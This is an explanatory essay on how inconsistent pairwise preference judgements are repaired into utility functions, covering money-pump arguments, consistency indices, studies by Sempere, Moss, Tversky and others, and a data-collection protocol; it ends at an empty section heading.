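# Repairing inconsistent pairwise judgements: how the choice of method shapes the utility function, and why consistency does not make it correct

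## Why circular judgements cannot be turned into a utility function without a choice

In a pairwise judgement, a person states which of two options is better, or by how much. Researchers in psychology, statistics, voting theory and machine learning collect such judgements because people find them easier to give than a ranking of a long list. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, cite an estimate that most people can rank only five to nine items at a time, and note that in tennis tournaments and wine tasting only pairwise comparisons are possible. Researchers usually want to summarise the judgements as a utility function, which assigns one number to each option, with higher numbers for the options the judge prefers. These numbers rank every option against every other, including pairs the judge never compared.

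A judge who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A has produced a cycle. Individuals do this, and a group voting by majority can do it even when each member's own ranking is consistent. No utility function fits a cycle, so anyone who wants a utility function must choose which judgements to overrule, average or leave unresolved. That choice can determine which option ranks highest.

### Three forms of pairwise judgement

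In the simplest pairwise judgement, a judge says only which option is better. A judge can also say how many times better it is. In *A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures*, Saaty (1977) had judges say which of two items has more of some property and how strongly more, on a scale from 1 to 9. He then filled in the reverse comparison with the reciprocal, so if A is worth 2 times B, B is worth half of A. One can also measure how often a judge, or a crowd of judges, prefers one option to the other, recorded as a share such as two times in three.

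Logarithms put ratios and shares on a common scale. In base 2, ratios of 2, 4 and one half become 1, 2 and −1, so a preference and its reverse differ only in sign, and multiplying ratios becomes adding logarithms. Shares are first converted to odds, so two times in three becomes odds of 2 to 1, whose logarithm is also 1. In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a judge prefers one option to another depends only on the difference between their scores, which equals the logarithm of the odds. Equal logarithms can still measure different things. "Sixteen times better" and "sixteen times in seventeen" both give 4, but the first describes how strong a preference is and the second how dependably a choice is made. These can differ because a person may pick a slightly better pen every time.

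### Why no numbers fit a cycle

Transitivity is the condition that a judge who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Numbers obey it automatically. As *p-orderings* (2025), a paper on ranking methods for elections, observes, 6 exceeds 4 and 4 exceeds 1, so 1 cannot exceed 6, and there is only ever one way to put numbers in order. The proof that a cycle has no utility function takes two lines. If a function u fitted the cycle, then

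u(A) − u(B) > 0, u(B) − u(C) > 0 and u(C) − u(A) > 0, so the sum of the three differences would be positive;

but every term in that sum appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum is 0.

The same cancellation rules out longer cycles. Replacing single answers with the share of times each option wins does not help much either. A random-utility model gives each option a fixed average worth and adds a random error at every choice. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) contains a short proof that, if the errors are independent and follow one common distribution, an option wins more than half of its contests against another exactly when its average worth is higher. The averages put any three options in order, so if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each more than half the time and over enough answers to rule out luck, errors of this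 kind cannot explain the cycle.

### The running example

A judge comparing three options says that A is worth 2 times as much as B, B is worth 4 times as much as C, and C is worth 16 times as much as A. The base-2 logarithms of these ratios are 1, 2 and 4.

Numerical consistency is a stricter test for graded answers like these than transitivity. It requires the logarithms for A over B and B over C to add up to the logarithm for A over C. Here 1 + 2 = 3, so A should be worth 8 times as much as C. The judge instead valued C at 16 times A, which makes the logarithm for A over C −4. The gap is 7 units, or a factor of 128. Jiang and colleagues describe the same test as a loop. Going from A to B to C and back to A should lead back to the starting score, so the logarithms for A over B, B over C and C over A should sum to 0, but here they sum to 7.

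A judge's answers can fail this test even if they contain no cycle. If the same judge had called A 3 times as good as C, the answers would clearly rank A first, B second and C third, but no scores would reproduce all three ratios. *Pairwise Ranking* (Tran, 2011) uses the term strong transitivity for the numerical condition, to distinguish it from the absence of cycles. Scores that reproduce every answer exist exactly when strong transitivity holds, and they are unique up to adding the same constant to all of them.

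### Why anyone repairs

If we leave the three answers as they are, the first difficulty is choosing when A, B and C are all available. The usual rule allows an option only if the judge prefers no other available option to it. This rules out all three, since the judge prefers C to A, A to B and B to C. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) considers a looser rule that rejects an option only if some rival both beats it and beats everything it beats. That rule permits all three options, so it doesn't help the judge choose between them.

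Circular judgements also make it unclear how to fill in pairs that nobody compared, even when one of the options is outside the circle. Jiang and colleagues mention a film-rating dataset with 99% of its entries missing, and filling such gaps is much of the point of a utility function. Suppose we add a fourth option D to the example, and the judge says only that D is worth 2 times B. If we compare D with A through B, the logarithm is 1 − 1 = 0, so D and A are equally good. If we go through B and then C, it is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, so D is worth 128 times A.

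The most famous reason is the money pump, an argument that someone can repeatedly take money from a judge with cyclic preferences. Gustafsson retells the original story, which Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published in 1955. A dean has three contracts: A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because the extra prestige is worth the small loss of salary, but prefers C to A, because the difference in pay is large. The candidate starts with A and pays the dean $20 to exchange it for C, then $20 to exchange C for B, and $20 to exchange B for A. The candidate now has the first contract back and $60 less, and the dean can start again.

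The argument needs assumptions, and critics have attacked most of them. One is that the candidate prefers A to B by enough to pay for the exchange. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* objects that a small enough fee need not exist, and that charging the fee with only a tiny probability does not solve the problem, because a physical device has to generate that probability. This seems a weak defence for the judge in the running example, who prefers one option to the other by a factor of two even in the weakest case.

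The more serious objection is that a candidate with foresight could avoid the loss. Suppose that only the last trade carries a fee and that the candidate knows all the offers in advance. A candidate holding B would pay to return to A, so accepting B means ending up with A less the fee. The candidate likes that less than C, and so stops at C and pays nothing. *Money-Pump Arguments* answers with a different sequence of offers. The dean first offers to close the deal on A at once for a small fee. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers to replace A with B, and if the candidate refuses that too, to replace A with C. The candidate reasons backwards. At the last offer the candidate would choose C over A, so the middle offer is really a choice between B and C, and the candidate would choose B. The opening offer is then a choice between B and A less the fee. The candidate prefers A less the fee,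 and so pays for a contract they already had, despite having perfect foresight.

Gustafsson argues that a candidate who resolves beforehand to refuse every offer, and sticks to that plan while still preferring C to A, acts against their own preference at the moment of choice. A candidate who changes the preference in order to stick to the plan avoids this conflict, but concedes that the original preferences were at fault and has in effect repaired them.

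The money pump is a poor forecast of actual losses. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) searched the literature and found 107 articles, but no demonstration that anyone had been continually exploited through intransitive choices. They also describe an experiment by Cherry, Crocker and Shogren on a related inconsistency, in which people choose one lottery but put a higher price on the other. The rate of these reversals started at 33%, halved after three rounds of exploitation and fell below 5% after the ninth. People apparently change their answers once they lose something by being inconsistent. But the money pump doesn't show them which answer to change, since refusing any one of the dean's three trades would have stopped it.

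### What a repair has to decide

A repair policy is a rule that turns inconsistent judgements into a consistent order or utility function. The essay *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* defines such a rule as a function from an inconsistent set of preferences to a collection of consistent sets. The collection can have several members because the judgements may not determine a single answer.

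In the running example, the three options have six possible orders. Three of these contradict one of the judge's answers, and the other three contradict two. Keeping as many answers as possible therefore leaves a three-way tie, and each of the tied orders has a different option at the top.

| Answer given up | What the other two answers imply instead | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|
| A is worth 2 times B | B is worth 64 times A | B, C, A |
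| B is worth 4 times C | C is worth 32 times B | C, A, B |
| C is worth 16 times A | A is worth 8 times C | A, B, C |

A policy may also adjust all three answers a little instead of reversing one, but this does not make the conflict any smaller. The judge's logarithms sum to 7 around the loop and the fitted logarithms sum to 0, so the corrections must sum to 7 under every policy. The policy only determines how that total is divided among the three answers.

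The three numbers do not determine which answers to correct. One person might give up the weakest answer because it takes the least to overturn. Another might distrust the most extreme answer, since a slip or a misread question could easily produce a 16. A statistician might spread the correction evenly, as least squares does here. All three policies are reasonable, but they put B, A and C first, respectively. Methods can also disagree when there are more items. Tran proved that for any two of three established numerical methods, and any two rankings of the same four or more items, some set of judgements leads the first method to one ranking and the second method to the other. The theorem does not show that such sets are common. There may also be no mistaken answer to find, since, as Jiang and colleagues point out, a single person who weighs several criteria can arrive at a cycle without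 error or noise.

### Coherence and accuracy

Here, a set of judgements is coherent, or consistent, if some utility function fits them all. A utility function is accurate, or correct, if it agrees with a stated target outside it. This distinction has a history in psychology. Dunwoody (2009), in *Introduction to the special issue*, credits Kenneth Hammond with promoting two kinds of criteria for human judgement: coherence criteria, which come from logic or another formal model, and correspondence criteria, which concern success in predicting or judging events.

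Each row of the table above is coherent, but the rows disagree about which option is best, so if the target has a single best option, at least two of them get it wrong. Saaty used consistency as a check on his judges, but warned in the same paper that improving it does not bring the answer closer to the real one. Arkes and colleagues give an example. A person who puts the probability that HIV does not cause AIDS at 99%, and the probability that it does at 1%, is coherent. A person who answers 99.9% that it does and 1% that it does not is incoherent, because the figures add up to more than 100%, but is much nearer the truth. Still, most researchers accept heavy inconsistency as grounds for challenging a ranking, according to *Inconsistency indices for incomplete pairwise comparisons matrices* (2019), though they dispute the stronger assumption that reliability falls steadily as inconsistency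 rises.

Anyone who calls a repaired utility function accurate has to say what it should match, and there are three targets to consider. One is the judge's later choices, such as whether the judge will take A or C if offered both next week. These choices can be observed, but if the judge keeps choosing in a circle, no utility function can predict more than two of the three pairs.

Another target is the preferences the judge would hold after seeing the cycle and thinking it over. These can differ from the judge's later choices. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* imagines an AI assistant learning a gambling addict's preferences. A utility function that predicts the addict's behaviour will rate the casino highly, even though the addict might not endorse that rating on reflection. Observing more choices does not show which preferences the addict would endorse, because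 any action fits a preference for it just as well as it fits a bias that causes it, a point the essay takes from earlier work by Mindermann and Armstrong.

The remaining target is a fact outside the judge. In one of Saaty's tests, the question was how much farther one city was from Philadelphia than another, and the answers could be checked against the actual mileages. For the dean's candidate, salary is a fact of this kind, but whether A is the better job is not, unless someone first chooses a measurable stand-in for "better".

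## Collecting judgements so that inconsistency can be seen and measured

A researcher can repair a judge's answers unintentionally by choosing which questions to ask. Suppose the judge in the running example compares A with B and B with C, but not C with A. A comes first, and no cycle is visible in the two answers. Leaving out the comparison of A with B instead would have put B first, and leaving out B with C would have put C first.

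These are the same three orders that a repair policy can reach by dropping one answer. Here, however, the researcher has dropped an answer by never asking the question, and nobody reading the results could tell.

### How a short questionnaire hides a cycle

The same thing happens with any number of options. If n − 1 comparisons link n options and one option is given a score of 0, each answer along the links fixes the score of one new option. No answers are left over to contradict the scores. Each further comparison closes a loop, and answers can contradict each other only around a loop. Fifteen options form 105 pairs, so 14 questions that link all the options yield a complete utility function, and the other 91 could show whether the judge agrees with it.

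Brunelli and Fedrizzi (2018), in *A general formulation for some inconsistency indices of pairwise comparisons*, say that n − 1 carefully chosen comparisons are enough to derive weights, but that analysts often ask experts for more to make the weights more robust. They quote the decision analysts Keeney and Raiffa, who recommended extra questions in 1976 and fully expected the answers to conflict.

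Survey designers normally leave out questions whose answers transitivity already implies, according to Battiston (2015), who ran a choice survey with 101 students in Venice. This saves respondents some effort, but it assumes the transitivity that a researcher might want to check. Battiston suggests that including a few of these apparently redundant questions may be better, because earlier surveys had found violations of transitivity.

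Sorting algorithms hide cycles less obviously, because each question depends on the answers so far. Merge sort, for example, splits a list in half, sorts each half, and merges the halves by repeatedly comparing the best remaining option on each side. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and the list is split with A in one half and B and C in the other. The judge picks B over C, then A over B, and the algorithm ranks A first without comparing A with C. Any two answers from a three-option cycle form a chain, so the order is always complete after two questions and the judge is never asked the third. B would have come first if it had been alone in its half, and so would C, so the winner depends on the starting order of the list, which is usually arbitrary.

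### Sempere's experiments

Nuño Sempere's *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions* (2021) presents a web tool that selects its questions by merge sort. Users enter how many times more valuable one item is than another, and the tool turns their answers into a utility function. Sempere considers it an advantage that loops such as A over B, B over C, C over A "don't happen". This is because the tool never asks the question that could complete a loop, so the user may still have circular preferences.

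The tool does reveal conflicts over how much more one item is worth than another. Merge sort sometimes covers all three pairs among three items, when one item turns out to lie between two others that the user has already compared. The three answers then always give a consistent order, but their ratios can still conflict. In one of Sempere's trials, an article on coal seam fires was judged to be worth about 50 times a forum comment, and a set of evaluations of organisations 100 times the article. Together these ratios imply that the evaluations were worth 5,000 times the comment, but the direct answer was about 1,000. A check that looked only for cycles would miss such conflicts and find every user of this tool perfectly consistent.

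Sempere preferred pairs to the simpler method of comparing every item with one fixed reference. That method asks only n − 1 questions for n items, so it cannot reveal any inconsistency, and a different reference might have produced different values.

In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), Sempere had six researchers use the tool for one to two hours each. "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. They compared 15 works, ranging from a comment on the movement's online forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. Sempere gave a paper on Goodhart's law a value of 1 and valued the other works relative to it.

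To do this, he took every route from an item to the reference that ran steadily up or steadily down in value. He multiplied the ratios along each route and took the geometric mean of the results. If three routes put an item at 60, 20 and 25 times the reference, the item gets a value of about 31. This averaging is already a repair policy, and it gives a route of three answers the same weight as a single direct answer, even though errors can build up along the longer route.

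The six researchers put the works in fairly similar orders, but their ratios conflicted badly. Misha Yagudin's answers made one work 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times as valuable as another by an indirect route, but when he compared the two directly he said 33 times. Gavin Leech took particular care to be consistent, and Sempere says he generally succeeded, but his answers made one work 10 times as valuable as another by one route and 50,000 times by another. Those figures differ by a factor of 5,000, compared with 128 in the running example, but there is no cycle because the same work is better by both routes.

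The researchers also disagreed about how widely the values spread. For Fin Moorhouse, the most and least valuable works were 5.1 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) apart. For Leech they were 12.6 apart, and the average across all six researchers was 7.6.

Sempere had hoped to combine the answers into a unit of research value that forecasters could use. He still thought combining noisy estimates could bring them closer to the truth, but worried that this might be a case of "garbage in, garbage out". Some of the noise may have come from the question itself, since people who interpret a question differently can disagree even if each of them is consistent. A few participants were unsure what "value" referred to, and Sempere later planned to specify whether he meant, for example, a work's total value or only the difference it made compared with a world without it.

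### Moss's reanalysis

The statistician Jonas Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, analysed the same answers with a regression model and was more impressed by them. In his model, each answer reflects the difference between two scores, plus an error:

log(stated value of i relative to j) = score of i − score of j + σ × random error

Moss uses σ, the typical size of the error, as an inconsistency score. A judge whose ratios all fit together scores 0. Five of the six researchers scored between 0.86 and 1.04. Since Moss uses natural logarithms, a score of 0.87 means that a typical answer is off by a factor of about 2.4. Leech tried hardest to be consistent but scored 2.22, which corresponds to a factor of about 9. When Moss removed four outliers from Leech's 36 answers, the score fell to 0.87, in line with the others.

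Moss also found fairly high agreement between the researchers, 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is weaker evidence against Sempere's worry than it seems, because the coefficient measures disagreement relative to the overall spread of values, which is enormous when a list runs from a forum comment to Shannon's paper. Two people can agree about most of that range and still differ tenfold on a particular work. Individual values also remained very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Leech's valuation of Shannon's paper ran from about 135 to 150,000 times the value of the Goodhart paper.

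Moss advises judges not to try to be consistent. A judge who remembers earlier answers and calculates the next one from them will produce ratios that fit together, but the later answers will add little new information and will depend on the order of the questions. Moss also sees no statistical reason to prevent cycles of comparisons. His model can handle cycles and repeated questions as long as the comparisons connect all the items.

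Extra questions do have a drawback. In a follow-up on surveys in economics and marketing, Moss points out that "how many times worse" is harder to answer than "which is worse", but only the harder question properly captures the scale of a preference.

### Two measures of inconsistency

Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith devised a measure that uses only the direction of each preference. It counts circular triads, which are sets of three options that form a cycle. If a judge has compared every pair without ties, each triple that isn't circular has exactly one option that beats the other two. An option with w wins is at the top of w(w − 1)/2 triples. Adding these up and subtracting them from the total number of triples leaves the number of circular triads, d:

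d = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all options

The coefficient of consistence compares d with the largest number of circular triads that n options allow:

ζ = 1 − 24d/(n³ − n) if n is odd, and ζ = 1 − 24d/(n³ − 4n) if n is even

A coefficient of 1 means there are no circular triads, and 0 means there are as many as possible. In the running example, every option wins once, so d = 1 − 0 = 1 and ζ = 1 − 24/24 = 0. This is the lowest possible score, but with three options the only other possible score is 1.

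Saaty's consistency ratio also takes the strength of each preference into account. It starts from a table in which each entry is the value of the row option divided by the value of the column option:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1/16 |
| B | 1/2 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 16 | 1/4 | 1 |

If the answers are consistent, multiplying this table by the options' true weights returns the same weights, n times as large. If they are inconsistent, the largest multiplier of this kind, called the principal eigenvalue or λmax, is greater than n. Saaty's consistency index measures the excess:

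CI = (λmax − n)/(n − 1)

The consistency ratio is CI divided by a random index, which is the average CI of tables filled in at random. In *Are inconsistent decision better?*, Ishizaka and Antoniades list Saaty's random index for three options as 0.58. Saaty regarded a ratio below 0.1 as acceptable, but Ishizaka and Antoniades call this limit arbitrary.

With three options, a shortcut gives λmax = 1 + p^(1/3) + p^(−1/3), where p is the product of the ratios round the loop. Here p = 2 × 4 × 16 = 128, so λmax is about 1 + 5.04 + 0.20 = 6.24. The index is 3.24/2 = 1.62, and the ratio is 1.62/0.58, or about 2.8. This is 28 times Saaty's limit and almost three times the average for random answers. The comparison with random answers is loose because the judge's 16 lies outside Saaty's scale of 1 to 9.

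The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions, as two other judges show. One gives the same answers as in the running example, except that A is worth 3 times C. The other's answers form a very mild cycle, in which each option is worth 1.2 times the next.

| Answers (A over B, B over C, C over A) | Cycle? | Product round the loop | Kendall's coefficient | Saaty's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 16 | Yes | 128 | 0 | 2.8 |
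| 2, 4, 1/3 | No | 2.67 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | Yes | 1.73 | 0 | 0.03 |

The judge with the mild cycle passes Saaty's test comfortably and gets the worst possible score on Kendall's. So a consistency ratio below 0.1 does not rule out cycles in the answers.

Researchers have proposed many other indices. Brunelli and Fedrizzi show that five of them follow the same three steps: calculate the product p for every triple, convert it into a size of violation, and combine the results. They differ partly in the last step, where some average over all triples and one takes only the largest violation. With 15 options there are 455 triples, and a single mistyped answer affects 13 of them, so an average might barely change while the worst-case index could jump. Reporting both kinds makes sense because together they show whether the inconsistency is widespread or, as with Leech, comes from a handful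 of answers.

Kendall's coefficient and Saaty's ratio, as given here, require an answer for every pair. Moss's σ works when some answers are missing, but it requires more than n − 1 answers, because otherwise the scores fit the answers perfectly and there are no errors to measure.

### Asking the judge to revise

Once a researcher has found a cycle, the obvious next step is to show it to the judge. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested how people respond. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first decided which rules they wanted used to make choices for them. Under transitivity, someone who picked lottery A over B and B over C would automatically get A over C. Of the participants, 83% accepted this rule, while only 11% accepted the opposite rule, which would give them C over A. Nielsen and Rehbeck had included the opposite rule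 to catch people who would agree to anything.

The participants then chose between lotteries with real money at stake, and 43% of those who had accepted transitivity broke it at least once. For each violation, they saw the rule beside their choices, with a neutral explanation that the rule implied different choices. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything alone. In 66% of the 41 transitivity violations, participants changed their choices to fit the rule. They dropped the rule in 5% and left the conflict in place in 17%. In the remaining 12%, they either did both or made changes that still broke the rule. Participants were not just obeying whatever rule was on the screen. When the conflict was with the opposite rule, nobody resolved it by changing their choices alone, and half the time they dropped the rule.

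The finding has held up better for transitivity than for most of the six rules in the experiment. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and compared revisions towards each rule with revisions towards its opposite. They found a reliable difference only for transitivity and for the rule that a choice between two options should not depend on whether a third is available. They then ran a new experiment with 451 people, which tested only the rule about third options and confirmed the result with a smaller effect.

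Bayle and colleagues also point out that two of the three sets of transitivity lotteries contained an option with a clearly higher expected value and a lower risk of a poor outcome. Breaking transitivity there was probably a lapse of attention, which is easy to recognise and correct. A judge whose cycle comes from weighing several criteria may be less willing to call it a mistake. Participants also learn the logic of the rules before they face their own violations, so *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes experiments of this type as involving some "education" or "preaching".

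Removing an inconsistency does not necessarily give people a utility function that represents them better. Linares Llamas (2009), in *Are inconsistent decisions better?*, tested this with graduate students and found that removing intransitivities did not improve how well their preferences were represented, so the effort might not be justified. According to Ishizaka and Antoniades, 18 students compared five compact cars, and the corrections were automatic. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement, and automatic corrections are little evidence of what the students would have changed themselves.

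Ishizaka and Antoniades compared automatic correction with revision by the judge. They asked 62 people to compare five ways of travelling to Gatwick airport, and 39 of them exceeded Saaty's limit of 0.1 for the consistency ratio. For these 39, the software produced one ranking from the original answers and another from automatically corrected ones. It also showed each participant their most inconsistent answer and let them change it, then moved on to the next, until the ratio fell below 0.1 or no answers remained. Every participant became more consistent. They then chose which ranking represented their preferences, without knowing how the software had produced each one. Thirteen picked the ranking from their revised answers, 14 the automatic one and 12 the original, which is almost exactly what random picking would produce.

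These results are compatible with Nielsen and Rehbeck's. People may want to obey transitivity and willingly change an answer to do so, yet not see the resulting ranking as more their own.

### Reconsidered answers and prompted answers

Software that works towards a threshold can also influence which option wins. In the running example, each of the three answers differs from the ratio of Saaty's weights by the same factor, the cube root of 128, or about 5, so the software would have to choose arbitrarily which one to show the judge first. Suppose it shows the comparison of C with A. If the judge changes "C is worth 16 times A" to "A is worth 3 times C", the consistency ratio drops to 0.09 and the software stops, with A ranked first. If it had shown the comparison of A with B instead, the judge could have reached 0.09 by saying that B is worth 24 times A, which would rank B first. If it had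 shown the comparison of B with C, the judge could have reached 0.09 by saying that C is worth 12 times B, which would rank C first.

A reconsidered answer is one that the judge changes after seeing the whole loop and finding a reason to think the earlier answer was wrong, such as having misread the question or forgotten a drawback of C. A judge may also change an answer only to clear the software's warning. Both kinds of change lower the consistency ratio, so the ratio cannot be used to tell them apart.

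A researcher can make the difference easier to see by showing all the answers in the loop side by side, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, and by offering "leave as it is" as an equal choice, without showing a score or setting a target. It also helps to ask the judge for a reason and to repeat the comparison some days later without showing the earlier answers. If the judge returns to the original answer, the revision probably reflected the prompt.

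Long sessions make revisions harder to interpret, because a judge may leave a late conflict unresolved only out of tiredness. Across all six rules, Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity and 40% at their last, a difference that could be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, in which people paid $1 to choose for themselves instead of following a rule, the figure rose from 33% to 65%.

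### A collection protocol

Before the first question, the researcher should decide what "better" or "more valuable" means and tell the judge. Doing so would have avoided some of the confusion in Sempere's study. The researcher should also fix the list of pairs in advance, so that no answer can remove a later question. Five options make only ten pairs, so the judge can compare them all. Fifteen options make 105 pairs, which may be too many, but the list should still connect every option to the rest and place each one in several loops. Leech's 36 answers were 22 more than the minimum needed to connect the options, enough for Moss to identify the ones that didn't fit.

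Each judge should see the questions in a different random order, with the side of the screen on which each option appears also chosen at random. Earlier answers can still affect later ones with this randomisation, but the effect will not favour the same option every time.

Some pairs should come up more than once, with other questions in between. If the judge says that A is worth twice as much as B on one occasion and half as much on another, the cycle may only reflect unsteady answering, which is one of several possible causes. However, Bureš, Ponce and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of trial repetition and problem size on the consistency*, found that when people repeated a task, their inconsistency fell if there were few criteria to compare and rose if there were many. Repeated answers are therefore best treated as additional data rather than as corrections to the originals.

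The judge should give all of these answers before seeing any conflicts, so that revision cannot affect the original judgements. The researcher should then store each revised answer beside the original, with the reason for the change, and record the order of the questions. Averages and corrected tables cannot replace this record. Moss could trace Leech's high score to four answers only because Sempere had published the raw data.

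## Finding out why the judgements run in a circle

Removing Leech's four outlying answers makes sense if they were slips, but if he was thinking of a different kind of value when he gave them, removing them threw away the only record of it. A researcher therefore needs some idea of why the answers were inconsistent before choosing a repair.

In the running example, suppose the judge mixed up the two sides of the screen on the last question and meant that A is worth 16 times C. The other two answers make A worth 8 times C, so all three would nearly agree and would rank A first. Reversing either of the other answers instead would leave the three disagreeing by a factor of at least 8. A slip on the last question is therefore a good guess. But a judge who looks at different features in different pairs could give the same answers, and would repeat them if asked again tomorrow.

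### Random error

People often answer the same question differently the second time. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, uses these reversals to estimate how often people choose against their own preference. Suppose each answer has the same chance e of being wrong, independently of the others. Two answers to the same question differ when exactly one of them is wrong:

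chance of a reversal = 2e(1 − e)

If 18% of repeated questions get different answers, e is 0.10.

Errors like these produce cycles even in a judge with a perfectly good order. A judge who really prefers A to B and B to C can answer in a circle by getting only A against C wrong, or by getting both of the other pairs wrong. If e is the same for every pair, the two chances add up to

e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

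The chance of a circular set of three is half the chance of a reversal, so a judge who reverses 18% of answers should give a circular set about 9% of the time. A much higher rate needs another explanation.

In practice, e is larger when the options are close. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, studied choices between gambles in a series where the prize falls as the chance of winning rises. Birnbaum estimates error rates of 11% to 13% for neighbouring gambles and 4% to 10% for gambles further apart, based on the answers of 327 people who made each choice twice. Cycles caused by error should therefore occur mostly among close options, and reverse or disappear when the judge answers again.

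If the cycle comes from random variation in the judge's answers, a suitable repair is to collect more answers and average them, giving less weight to pairs on which the judge's answer keeps changing. This works without deciding which answer was the mistake. Averaging does not remove an error that goes in the same direction every time, and such an error may not cause a cycle at all.

### Switching attributes

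The dean's candidate in the money pump chose by prestige when the salaries were $500 apart and by salary when they were $1,000 apart. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, calls this rule a lexicographic semiorder. The chooser compares the options on the most important attribute and uses the next attribute only if the difference on the first is below some threshold. Differences that are each small enough to ignore can add up to one that is too large to ignore, and then the choices form a cycle.

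Tversky built five gambles to catch people using this rule:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so a difference of 1/24 was easy to overlook. Tversky first tested 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who mostly chose the gamble with the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but preferred e to a. They compared every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions, with other gambles mixed in so that they wouldn't remember their earlier answers.

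Six of the eight participants had cycles in their majority choices. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Another participant described the rule almost exactly in an interview afterwards. When asked whether the rule might lead to intransitive choices, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

Tversky argued that random choices would have produced as many cycles in one direction as in the other, whereas all of these ran in the predicted direction. That rules out random choice, but it is weaker evidence against occasional error. If a judge has a real order, a cycle in one direction takes one slip and a cycle in the other takes two, so with e at 0.10 the first is nine times as common. The percentages are more persuasive, since 15% is far from a near-tie.

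The spacing of the gambles also mattered. Tversky tested 36 other students on three sets of gambles in a single session. Thirteen met the criterion for a cyclic pattern on the original set, but only six did when he doubled the size of the steps in the chance of winning. We would expect this if the cycles depend on differences small enough to ignore.

Knowing the rule behind the judgements helps a researcher repair them. In the first participant's majority choices, every gamble wins two of its four comparisons, so counting wins cannot rank them, and Kendall's coefficient is 0. But the participant probably ignored a real difference in the chance of winning when comparing neighbouring gambles, and considered it when comparing distant ones. A researcher who therefore trusts the distant comparisons would put e above a. The researcher could also ask people to rate each gamble separately, since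 Tversky expected people to judge options as wholes when they see them one at a time.

Tversky doubted that choosing by such a rule is necessarily irrational. He thought it could be a good approximation that saves effort and fails mainly when someone designs the options to exploit it. His everyday example is a car buyer who agrees to power steering, a radio and power brakes because each adds little to the price. By the end the buyer has spent $504 on extras and would rather have the basic car.

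### Choosing by a majority of attributes

A judge can also go round in a circle without ignoring any attribute. Suppose three jobs have these scores out of 10, and the judge always picks the job that is better on more attributes:

| Job | Pay | Interest | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 7 | 10 |

A beats B on pay and location, B beats C on pay and interest, and C beats A on interest and location. A careful judge who always chooses the option that is better on two of the three criteria will give the same three answers every time, so repeating the questions won't remove the circle.

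The cycle arises because the judge counts attributes without considering the size of each difference. A is 7 points worse than B on interest and only 2 points better on location, but both differences count the same. Tversky proved a general result about judges who compare options one attribute at a time. Such a judge turns each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, adds these up, and prefers the option with the positive total:

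x is preferred to y if f₁(difference on attribute 1) + f₂(difference on attribute 2) + … > 0

He showed that with three or more attributes, this guarantees transitivity only if every f is a straight line, so that a difference twice as large always counts twice as much. The theorem covers functions that rise continuously. Counting attributes is an extreme case, in which f jumps from −1 to 1 when the difference changes sign.

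The natural repair is to ask the judge how much each attribute matters and add up the weighted scores. With equal weights, C comes first with 20, against 19 for B and 17 for A. Counting pay double puts A first, with 26 against 25 and 23. Counting interest double puts B first, with 28 against 27 for C and 19 for A. The three pairwise answers contain no information about these weights, so anyone who repaired the judgements using only those answers would be choosing the weights for the judge.

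### Merged judges

The table also works if its columns stand for people. One voter ranks the jobs A, B, C; another ranks them B, C, A; and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this kind of cycle in 1785.

Each voter is consistent, so the cycle disappears when the researcher separates the answers by person. Nobody made a mistake, so it would be misleading to call the repair "correcting an error". Choosing A overrules the two voters who prefer C to A, choosing B overrules the two who prefer A to B, and choosing C overrules the two who prefer B to C. Giving points for first, second and third place produces a three-way tie. With a single judge, the researcher can ask how much pay matters, but here someone has to decide whose preferences should count for more, or find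 a fair procedure such as drawing lots.

One person's choices can run in a circle, just as the majority votes of three people can. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine an academic adviser who teaches in a different building on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, and always prefers to meet her student at the nearest place. Her order is A, B, C on one day, B, C, A on another and C, A, B on the third. Over many meetings, she picks A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. She seems irrational to her student even though she follows the same rule every time. A single utility function would serve her badly, and the better repair is a separate function for each day.

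### Do individuals have stable cycles?

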